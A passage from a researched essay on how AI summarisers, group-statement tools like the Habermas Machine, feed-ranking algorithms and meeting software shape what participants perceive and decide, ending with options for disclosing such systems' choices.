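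Popularity is a poor guide in deliberation, because one fact can undermine a reason that many people have given. If the limit really is eighteen tons, Dunne's evidence about forty-ton trucks shows that drivers are breaking it, no matter how many people repeat her argument. Popularity is a reasonable guide in an opinion poll, which measures how many people hold a view.

Summaries organised by theme can also hide disagreement, because a dissenting remark gets much of its meaning from the remark it answers. If Dunne's claim appears under "business" and Pratt's reply under "engineering", a reader learns that the bridge has a weight limit but not that anyone disputed Dunne. A statement of support can likewise lose its conditions. "Ibarra supports closure if there is an ambulance route" may be shortened to "Ibarra supports closure", which looks like a harmless simplification to anyone who wasn't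 there.

### How well language models cover minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test of 18 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers asked a different group of 300 Americans to write an opinion on each of ten questions, and had the models summarise between 10 and 300 opinions at a time. To score the summaries, they recruited another 4,500 people, who each wrote an opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. They then trained a small model to predict such ratings, and used it to score every summary against every opinion.

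For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. All the models represented these self-described minorities less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. A gap of 0.08 corresponds to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale that the human raters used.

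The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in their content. For most models, these scored on average 0.03 lower than other opinions on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When they picked opinions at random instead, the difference was 0.001 to 0.002, so the gap doesn't come merely from comparing a small group with a large one.

Of the opinions that either method classed as minority views, fewer than 10 percent were classed that way by both. Some people who considered themselves a minority had expressed a common view, such as being unsure about tariffs and wanting more data. One unusual opinion came from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha. Leaving kombucha out of a policy summary seems sensible, so a lower score for unusual opinions isn't always a fault. Pratt's remark is as rare as the one about kombucha but matters far more to the decision, and a measure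 based only on rarity can't distinguish them.

The results also depend on an imperfect scoring model. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, which was much better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose language model the researchers tried but still leaves plenty of room for error. The model might, for example, underrate how well a summary covers an unusually worded opinion. An average gap of 0.03 could also mean either that summaries represent every unusual opinion slightly less well or that they omit a few completely, which would be much worse for the people whose opinions are left out.

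This test shows that models can underrepresent minority views even when the text they receive has no transcription or speaker-labeling errors. Because people wrote these opinions alone, the test doesn't show whether a meeting summary preserves who contradicted whom.

As a possible remedy, *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) proposes giving the model a smaller set of opinions, already balanced across topics and viewpoints, because models tend to give too much weight to the majority in an uncontrolled set. Whoever defines the viewpoints then makes the important choice. If nobody creates a category for the weight limit, Pratt's opinion may not reach the model at all.

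Another approach has the model work out how common each opinion is before it writes the summary. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), this can help larger models cover minority opinions but works less consistently with smaller ones, which may not do the counting step well.

### When people remember the summary instead

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, found that a misleading summary can distort what people recall of an event they watched themselves. People who attended a meeting may therefore fail to catch a bad summary of it.

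SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study that began by checking how often AI summaries of video are wrong. The researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarise two animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian in at least 300 words. Of the 20 summaries collected, 19 didn't mention that the car hit anyone. The result shows that a long and fluent summary can omit the main event. However, two clips and one prompt are too few to establish a general error rate, and a meeting summary usually starts from a transcript instead of video.

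In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips, in which the car approached either a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then took a memory test. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that 83.6 percent of people who read an accurate summary remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8 percent of those who read a misleading one. The question had only two options, so people who had forgotten the sign would have been right about half the time. Telling people that an AI had written the summary made no difference.

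Part of the 39-point gap may come from accurate summaries refreshing people's memories, rather than misleading ones damaging them. Some people may also have remembered the right sign but trusted the summary over their own memory. The result for a council could be much the same, because a member who defers to a wrong summary won't correct it.

Other evidence is weaker. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, people who read a misleading summary had only slightly more false memories than people who didn't, and the difference could have been due to chance. The effect was clearer among people who used a misleading chatbot.

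Timing might explain some of the disagreement. SmarterArticles points to a 1978 study of 1,242 people by Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, in which misleading information distorted memory more when people received it just before the memory test than right after the event. Sim, Eiger and Kohno's participants read the summary shortly before the test. If the same applies to meetings, a summary that councillors reread on the day of a vote could distort their memories more than one they read right after the meeting.

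The researchers deliberately put the wrong sign into the misleading versions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a summary leaves something out. A summary that named the wrong weight limit would be similar to those versions, but one that omitted Pratt's remark would be different, and people who heard him might still remember it well.

The findings cast doubt on a traditional safeguard. Before approving minutes, councils ask members whether the draft matches what they remember. If members read an AI summary first, their memories are no longer independent of the software whose work they are checking.

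### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

A summary describes what different people think, while a group statement tries to express something they can all endorse. The best-known AI system for writing such statements is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Its developers introduced it in 2024 after experiments with 5,734 participants in Britain. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the process:

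1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a number of candidate statements, for example 32, that try to capture the group's common ground.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes, and the group sees one or more of the winners.
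5. Participants rank the statements they see, and the software returns the overall winner.
6. Each person writes a critique of the winner. The system generates and ranks revised statements using the critiques, the original opinions and the first statement.
7. Participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to this success.

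An election doesn't guarantee a compromise, though. Suppose the machine predicted these rankings for five people discussing the bridge:

| | Keep it open | Close it once there is an ambulance route | Close it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Two people | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

The Habermas Machine can use the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. Here "keep it open" wins because it beats each alternative by three votes to two, even though two people rank it last. Nobody ranks the ambulance option last, and a rule that prioritized the least satisfied person would select it.

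In practice, the machine may rarely propose anything as one-sided as "keep it open", because its developers trained the first model on statements that participants had rated highly. A fair result therefore depends on which candidate statements the machine writes as well as how it counts the votes. The 2024 system prevented exact duplicates but had no special mechanism for making the candidates represent different views.

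An earlier version considered how strongly each person would like a statement. Its developers tried several rules, including one that weighted everyone equally and one that considered only the most dissatisfied person. Tessler and colleagues explain that such rules require comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and that people could gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings avoid both problems, but they don't distinguish someone who slightly prefers another statement from someone who finds the winning one intolerable.

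### Testing whether the machine favours the majority

To find out how much influence majorities and minorities had, the developers used text embeddings. A model converts each opinion and statement into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. A simplified version of the test treats the group statement $\mathbf{g}$ as a mixture of the average minority opinion $\mathbf{a}$ and the average majority opinion $\mathbf{b}$:

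$$\mathbf{g} \approx w\,\mathbf{a} + (1-w)\,\mathbf{b}$$

The weight $w$ estimates the minority's influence. With one dissenter in a group of five, a statement that reflected everyone proportionally would have $w = 0.2$. A lower value would mean that the statement favoured the majority.

The first statements gave minorities weight roughly in proportion to their size. The statements revised after the critiques gave them more than that, probably in part because people who dislike a statement have more to criticise. This offers some reassurance that the machine doesn't simply leave out dissenting views, at least in groups of up to five.

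However, the test is somewhat ad hoc. Nothing in democratic theory implies that a fair statement lies at the weighted average of opinions in a language model's embedding space, and a different embedding model could give a different answer. Embeddings also reflect topic and wording, not just position. "Close the bridge once there is an ambulance route" and "close the bridge even without an ambulance route" might well have similar embeddings, although they differ on the one thing Ibarra cares about.

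Tessler and colleagues accept that the measure is imperfect, because common ground often involves a new idea or framing rather than an average of the original opinions. Someone might propose closing one lane, which neither side had suggested. They call for more work on measuring how well a group statement represents different perspectives. They also detected no relationship between biases in the statements and changes in participants' views, which is a useful second check on whether the machine was steering people.

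Proportional influence also may not be what Pratt needs. The original system aggregated opinions without evaluating their substance, so it would treat his figure as one view among five. If the limit is eighteen tons, giving his figure a fifth of the weight makes little sense.

### Whether participants can correct how the machine represents them

Tessler and colleagues argue that the reward model must be equally accurate for everyone, because its predictions effectively serve as each person's vote. Language models may predict preferences less well for people who usually communicate in non-standard English or another language. The 2024 training data also included too few people over 65, which could put Pratt at a disadvantage. The machine performed equally well with a more representative British sample, but they say it still needs to be tested separately for specific groups.

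They suggest showing participants the predicted rankings during the discussion so people can correct mistakes. The system could also ask someone a clarifying question when its prediction is uncertain. Correcting a ranking would probably be more precise than writing a critique. If the machine wrongly predicted that Ibarra would be happy with immediate closure, Ibarra could fix that prediction directly instead of writing a critique and hoping the next statement reflected it.

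Individual corrections can miss omissions because participants in these experiments didn't interact with one another directly. Each could judge whether the statement reflected their own opinion but couldn't easily tell whether it had left out someone else's. If Pratt didn't notice that the weight limit was missing, Ibarra would have no reason to mention it.

The first round of corrections is especially important in larger groups. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then combine those statements ten at a time, and finally combine the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, so the process would be easier to check than a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

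But suppose 30 residents know about the weight limit, and each is the only one who does at a table of ten. If all 30 tables leave the point out of their statements, it can't reach the second round. The same 30 people sitting together would fill three tables and be hard to ignore. Asking each table what its statement left out would reduce this risk.

Software for ordinary meeting summaries could borrow some of these ideas by showing each speaker the sentences about them, with a link to the recording, before anyone else receives the summary. Checking a few sentences takes little time, so this should avoid the overload that Beacock and Saltz's facilitators feared. It would be safer, given Sim, Eiger and Kohno's results, to ask speakers to write down their main point before they see the draft. Pratt would then write "the limit is eighteen tons, so Dunne's trucks are over it", and could compare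 that with the draft's "raised technical concerns".

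## What experiments on feed ranking show

The main experiments on AI facilitators used discussions of five or ten minutes. Social media researchers have changed what thousands of people saw in their feeds for weeks or months, then asked about their political attitudes. Ranking a feed is a form of private curation, and these are by far the largest experiments on whether curation changes what people think. Scrolling through a feed isn't deliberation, though, since most people aren't trying to reach a decision when they scroll.

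### How software ranks a feed

X, formerly Twitter, released the working settings of its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), whose title means "Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like". JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's guide to the code, describes how it produces a feed:

1. The software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
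2. A model predicts how likely this user is to react to each post in each of about sixty ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it.
3. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the totals, puts the posts in order and shows the top 35 or so.

For a user $u$ and a post $p$, the total in step 3 is

$$\text{score}(u,p) = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i \mid u,p)$$

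In the August code, the weight $w$ was 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. In the invented example below, Hale follows Dunne, Pratt and Vu on X. The table shows the software's predictions and leaves out the other reactions.

| Post | Like | Reply | Copy link | Score | Score if a reply has weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunne: "Forty-ton trucks cross every day" | 10% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
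| Pratt: "The limit's eighteen" | 6% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Vu: "Concrete fell beside a parked car" | 20% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Dunne's score is $0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.04 \times 5 + 0.002 \times 20 = 0.29$, so Hale reads her post first. If an engineer lowers the weight of a reply from 5 to 2, Pratt moves to the top and Dunne drops to the bottom, even though the posts and predictions have not changed.

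The large negative weight on reports multiplies the predicted chance that this particular user will report the post, not the number of reports the post has received. If the software predicted a one-in-2,000 chance that Hale would report Dunne's post, its score would fall by about 0.12, enough to put it last.

X often changes these weights. In March 2023, a predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted reposts, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*. By early December 2026, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

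The ranking formula counts a furious reply the same as a grateful one. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes research that found X's software prioritizes engagement above all else and learns to show people more of what they hate.

Some of the adjustments in step 4 affect whether users see disagreement. The software multiplies the score of any reply by 0.75, even when the user follows its author. If Pratt posted "the limit's eighteen" as a reply to Dunne, the post's score would fall from 0.24 to 0.18, below Vu's. The software also keeps only the highest-scoring post from each conversation, so Hale's feed might include Dunne's claim but not the reply that contradicts it. The model scores each candidate independently, so it can't raise a post's score for correcting something Hale is about to read.

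### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds that summer and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the study separately tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

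Each column in the table starts with the feed people had been using and ends with the one they used during the study.

| | Chronological throughout | Chronological to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Algorithmic to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
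| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people toward conservative positions by 5 to 7 percentage points on these questions. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The experiment that tested switching it off had three times as many people, so it would very probably have detected an equal shift in the opposite direction.

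Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. A person can change their mind about the war in Ukraine within a few weeks and still identify just as strongly as a Democrat.

The direction of the shift fits what the algorithm showed. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen on each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one. From the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, the share of posts from news organisations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 percent, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 percent.

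Switching the algorithm off didn't undo its effect, and Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people kept following accounts they had found through it. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who stayed on the chronological one. Following an account also puts its posts in the chronological feed, and the researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would now contain 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it introduced, so much of what they see is still a result of its selection.

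The table fits this account. The three groups that had used the algorithm at some point gave similar answers, and only the group that had stayed off it differed. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign the starting feeds. Users who had picked the chronological feed were older, better educated and more often white. Reweighting the data to balance these characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but the two groups could also differ in something nobody measured, such as how much they like to control what they read. A better test would switch the algorithm on for a group of people and later switch it off for half of them.

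### Moving hostile posts up or down

Gauthier and colleagues compared two complete feeds, which differed in many ways. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, changed only the position of one kind of post. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

The researchers did this without X's help by using a browser extension that participants installed. When someone opened X, the extension intercepted the feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged posts with at least four of them. The server then returned the feed in a new order. This added about three seconds when the feed first loaded in every group, including the control groups.

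The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and feeds kept their original order for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved flagged posts so far down that participants saw 91 percent fewer of them than the control group did. In the other, with 529 people, it added flagged posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that matched the user's politics.

Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised ratings by 2.1 degrees (confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and seeing more lowered them by 2.5 degrees (0.2 to 4.8). These intervals are wide, but chance is a less likely explanation because opposite treatments produced opposite effects of similar size.

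When asked afterwards, 74 percent of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, and the others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. People reported about 5 points less anger out of 100 while scrolling through the calmer feed, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

The participants all identified with a party, used X on a computer and had feeds with at least 5 percent political content, so the effect might be smaller for other people. The researchers took their last measurement the day after the experiment ended, so they couldn't tell how long the warmth lasted.

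A longer experiment suggests that such an effect can persist while the change continues. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five alternatives to the platforms' own rankings, such as adding reliable news or favouring posts that both parties would value. On average, these narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by 1.5 degrees, partly because participants felt cooler toward their own side. The researchers found no effect on knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

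### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The largest earlier studies found no change in attitudes. Meta, which owns both platforms, ran them with outside academics during the 2020 US election.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language. Their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

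In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the popular theory that people become more extreme because their feeds surround them with others who agree. For three months, they cut the share of content from politically like-minded sources from 54 percent to 36 percent among 23,377 Facebook users, and found no measurable effect on eight kinds of attitude. Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that another experiment, which removed reshared posts from people's feeds, also left polarization unchanged.

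Critics have questioned how far these studies generalise. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiments to limit false claims of voter fraud. People who kept the algorithmic feed therefore had a stricter version of it than usual. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent around that time. This weakens the claim that Facebook's normal algorithm shows people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would, but it doesn't show that the normal algorithm would have changed anyone's attitudes.

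### How the results fit together

The studies conflict less than they appear to. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from Meta users who had used it for years and found no change in attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X and also found no change. They did find a change when they switched the algorithm on for people who had been avoiding it, which Guess and colleagues didn't test. If the accounts people follow preserve the algorithm's influence after it is switched off, three months of a chronological feed would be a poor way to measure that influence.

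The feeds also contained different amounts of politics. Political posts made up about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, roughly half of the posts Gauthier and colleagues collected from X, and a third of the posts that participants saw in the study by Piccardi and colleagues. Reordering a mostly nonpolitical feed is unlikely to have much political effect.

Some interventions were also less targeted than others. Facebook's chronological feed reduced uncivil language but increased political and untrustworthy content, changes that could have pushed attitudes in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they expected to cause hostility.

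The finding of "no measurable effect" in 2020 is compatible with a small real effect. Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook study could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Stray and colleagues found an average effect of 0.027 on their polarization index, which is less than a quarter of that and too small for the Facebook study to detect. The shift Gauthier and colleagues found was 0.12, equal to the smallest effect the Facebook study could rule out.

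It is unclear why switching X's entire algorithm on didn't change affective polarization, while moving hostile posts did. Perhaps the algorithm promoted too little hostile content, relative to the chronological feed, to make a difference in seven weeks. In an earlier study of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, users felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts the algorithm had chosen than after reading posts from a chronological feed. But the researchers asked about each post right after people read it, and such reactions may fade.

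Overall, the evidence suggests that ranking can shift attitudes a little, mainly where a feed contains plenty of politics and the change targets posts that matter. None of these experiments could measure the effect of a platform changing everyone's feed, because people would then adapt their posts to the new ranking. That could make the total effect larger.

### From feeds to meetings

It is tempting to apply these results directly to a council. The argument would go like this:

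1. Software that changes which contributions people see can change their attitudes without their noticing.
2. Meeting software also changes which contributions people see and hear without their noticing.
3. Meetings don't differ from feeds in any way that would prevent the effect.
4. So meeting software can change what participants think, and perhaps how they vote.

Piccardi and colleagues provide good evidence for premise 1, because most of their participants noticed nothing. Gauthier and colleagues' results are less relevant, since their participants knew which feed they were using.

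Premise 2 is true of many of the systems in the council chamber. Hale may be even less suspicious than someone on X, since people expect feeds to leave things out but don't expect that of meetings.

Meetings resemble feeds less closely in how often people are exposed to the ranking. Piccardi and colleagues' participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, and the changed ranking applied for a week. A two-hour meeting with 45-second turns has 160 turns, about as many as the posts in one day of scrolling. A council that meets every week with the same equipment is a closer match if the camera and the noise suppressor miss Pratt each time. Meetings have no "follow" button, but councillors who have never heard Pratt make a good point could stop inviting him to speak, which would have a similar effect.

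Premise 3 is the weakest. Meetings differ from feeds in several ways, although some of the differences would make curation more powerful.

**Group size.** On a platform with millions of users, losing one post rarely matters, because somebody else has probably said the same thing. In the council chamber, only Pratt mentioned the weight limit. Changes in individual votes can also quickly affect a small group's decision. For example, five councillors might each have an independent 50 percent chance of voting to close the bridge. If curation raises that chance to 55 percent for all five, the chance of a majority for closure rises from 50 to 59 percent. If it raises the chance only for Hale, the group's chance rises by about 2 points, because Hale's vote decides the outcome only when the other four are split evenly. Real councillors influence one another, so these figures only illustrate why curation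 shared by a whole group can matter more than curation that reaches one member.

The feed experiments lasted days or months, while a council may vote after two hours. Less exposure should mean less influence, but opinions about a bridge are probably easier to change than feelings about a political party. Similarly, Gauthier and colleagues found that views on current events changed but party identification didn't. In the televised debate experiment by Davis and colleagues, a false approval line affected viewers' judgements within 90 minutes. Short-lived emotions may also matter more in a meeting. The anger that Piccardi and colleagues measured had faded by the final survey, but people who vote straight after a heated discussion could still be angry.

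X ranks posts by the reactions it expects, which consistently favours posts that provoke them. A company that sells noise suppression has no obvious commercial reason to make one side of a debate clearer than the other. Its errors would favour one side of the bridge debate only if the quiet speakers happened to be unevenly divided between the sides. The conservative shift on X is therefore not evidence of which way any shift in a meeting would go. The difference is smaller for products that developers tune on users' ratings, such as Cutler and colleagues' camera system, because pleasing viewers and keeping them engaged are similar goals.

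Someone who disagrees with a post can reply, but the same software ranks the reply, and X gives replies a 25 percent penalty from the start. In a meeting, everyone hears an objection. Objecting aloud is therefore a safeguard against shared curation, such as the facilitator program's prompt about costs, but not against private curation that neither Hale nor Pratt knows about.

Because of these differences, the feed experiments can't show how much curation changes opinions in meetings. They make it reasonable to suspect that unnoticed selection affects what participants think, but a two-degree change in feelings toward a party can't be converted into a probability that Hale votes differently. Researchers could measure the effect in meetings directly. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes a British experiment by Hobolt and colleagues in which people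 discussed immigration policy over Zoom, in groups with either similar or mixed political views. The same design could test curation if researchers added a camera or a summary that randomly left out some speakers.

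## Should the system disclose its choices?

If the councillors knew that their camera software ignored short remarks, they could ask people to repeat them. Since they don't know, they carry on as if Hale had seen and heard everything. This basic case for disclosure is stronger for meetings than for feeds, because the people in a meeting are making a decision together.

### The argument for telling participants

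The case can be set out in steps:

1. People making a joint decision judge the arguments, and one another, by what they see, hear and read.
2. Software changes what they see, hear and read in ways they can't detect.
3. People making a joint decision have a right to know about influences on it that they can't detect.
4. If they know what the software did, they can correct its mistakes or object to its rules.
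5. So the software should disclose its choices to them.

This can happen without anyone meaning to influence the meeting. The engineers who built the noise suppressor have no opinion about the bridge, but Hale still lost the number eighteen because of the suppressor.

Hale missed a fact that undermines Dunne's argument, and this matters whether or not tinny sound lowers anyone's opinion of Pratt. If a slightly rough voice were Hale's only problem, disclosure might be more trouble than it was worth. A sceptic could accept that people judge by what they perceive but argue that small changes in perception seldom matter, and the modest effects in the experiments on audio quality give this argument some support.

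People often know less about curation than its designers might assume. In *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) studied 40 Facebook users and found that 25 didn't know software was choosing the posts in their feeds. Some had blamed their friends for the missing posts. Remote participants in a discussion can see the camera cutting between speakers, and many have heard of noise suppression, but even someone who knows all about noise suppression can't tell that it has just removed a particular word.

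### Chairs, mediators and privacy

The claim that participants have a right to know is more controversial. A human chair also decides who speaks, and nobody expects the chair to log the reasons. But the chair works in full view of the participants, who can't see a noise suppressor turn down a consonant. A log would give them roughly as much information about the software as they get about the chair by watching.

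Professional mediators are a closer comparison, because they do some of their work in private. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, require mediators to disclose any known conflict of interest that could reasonably raise a question about their impartiality. The parties can then agree to continue, but the mediator must withdraw if the conflict might reasonably seem to undermine the integrity of the mediation. The *European Code of Conduct for Mediators* (2004) requires mediators to make sure the parties understand the process and the mediator's role in it, and to try to be seen to act impartially.

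Neither code requires mediators to record whom they interrupted or whose words they paraphrased. Both protect confidentiality, so a mediator who meets one side alone can't freely repeat what that side said. The codes therefore support explaining the process in advance and disclosing conflicts of interest, but not reporting every choice.

Conflict-of-interest rules for mediators apply to people, not to software companies, but they are clearly relevant here. Crestron's camera system lets an installer give one seat priority. If a mayor who wanted a bridge closed had that seat, the system would be giving priority to one side. A mediator with a comparable tie to one side would have to tell the parties.

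Disclosure can also invade someone's privacy. Suppose Ibarra wears a hearing device that suppresses some voices. Telling the whole council would reveal Ibarra's hearing difficulty, and colleagues have no general right to know how well each member hears. They do have an interest in Ibarra hearing the fire chief's evidence before voting. The council could protect both interests by having the chair repeat key facts and ask every member to confirm them, so that nobody needs to explain why they missed something. The device should still alert Ibarra when it is suppressing a voice, which goes further than Conversation Focus's notification that it has turned on.

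Speakers may also want to hide that a point comes from them. *Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed-reality system that raises points for people who are reluctant to raise them. A user privately chooses one of several points the system has drafted. Bob, an animated character everyone can see through their headsets, then raises a hand and makes the point aloud without saying who chose it.

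Half of the 16 people who tried Bob reported using it to make a point they did not say aloud, while only three reported doing so with an anonymous text board. This small preliminary study makes it plausible that some points would go unsaid if Bob named the people behind them. Members of a group can know how Bob works without knowing whose point it is conveying, so a right to know about the software's influence doesn't have to include a right to know everything that passes through it.

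### What disclosure does to judgement and trust

Knowing about an influence doesn't always remove it. In one of Lassiter's experiments on filmed confessions, explicitly warning viewers about the camera angle did not eliminate its effect. Labels on AI summaries and warnings about video quality have failed in the same way.

Disclosure can make things worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to $24, perhaps because they felt that people who had been warned could look after themselves. The average estimate also rose, from about $17 to $18, so people didn't discount the advice enough. A company that publishes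 a notice about its noise suppressor might likewise feel less pressure to fix it.

Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. For instance, students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. But trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use, so not disclosing it also carries a risk.

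Unlike the professor, who chose to use AI, Pratt didn't choose the council's noise suppressor, but listeners might still hold it against him. In *Artificial Intelligence in Communication Impacts Language and Social Relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy by text chat, some with suggested replies they could click on. The more people suspected their partner of using the suggestions, the less cooperative they thought the partner was, but partners who actually used more of them came across as more cooperative. A good notice would therefore say "the council's software cut off the end of that sentence", not "Pratt is using AI-processed audio".

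Explaining a system's choices can preserve users' trust, but adding more detail can reduce it. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied 103 online students who graded each other's work, with software adjusting the grades. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless it explained how it had calculated the grade. When the system also showed them the raw scores, their trust fell again.

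The most encouraging result comes from Eslami and colleagues, who showed participants the posts that Facebook's software had left out of their feeds. Many were surprised or angry at first, but months later participants were about as satisfied with Facebook as before and felt more in control of it.

These results suggest that disclosure works better for missing information than for distorted impressions. A long close-up of Dunne might make Hale overestimate her importance, and a warning leaves Hale to guess how much to correct for it. Changing the shot would probably work better, as it did with the filmed confessions. But if the software gives Hale the words "the limit's eighteen", Hale doesn't have to correct for anything.

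No published experiment appears to have measured how a group's decision changes when a meeting system restores a lost remark. In the hidden-profile experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, hearing more facts didn't lead groups to better choices, which is a reason not to expect too much from restoring remarks.

### Too many choices to report

A noise suppressor could report the few speaking turns in which it may have removed speech. It can make about 230 million adjustments in a two-hour meeting, too many for anyone to read, but people care about whether a remark got through, and a meeting of that length might have only 160 turns.

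Even this could produce too many warnings. Suppose the software damages 8 of the 160 turns. A warning system catches 6 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 152, which is about 8 more. Fewer than half of its 14 warnings would then be correct, and Hale might soon ignore them all. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) caution against this habituation, which they call "banner blindness". Flagging only severe losses would reduce the number of warnings but miss more of the mild losses.

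People might also use what they learn to game the system. If Dunne knew about a two-second rule, she could start each interruption with "well, let me just say this" to make sure the camera switched to her. Guides for developers and marketers already list X's published ranking weights for each reaction.

Even when the rules are secret, people who know the installer or have time to experiment can still game them. Members of a group can also see when Dunne pads her interruptions, and the chair can tell her to stop, which is harder to do with millions of strangers on X. If a rule rewards padding, the council has good reason to know about it and ask for a better one.

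### Four ways to disclose

Software can tell people about its choices in several forms, which differ in cost and in what they can reveal.

- A *standing notice* describes the system and its rules before the meeting.
- A *live indicator* shows that the software is changing something now, such as an icon beside a speaker whose sound it has cut.
- A *decision log* records individual choices and the reasons for them, such as "seat 14 spoke for one second; no cut, under the two-second minimum".
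- *Access to the unprocessed record* lets people check the original sound, image or text.

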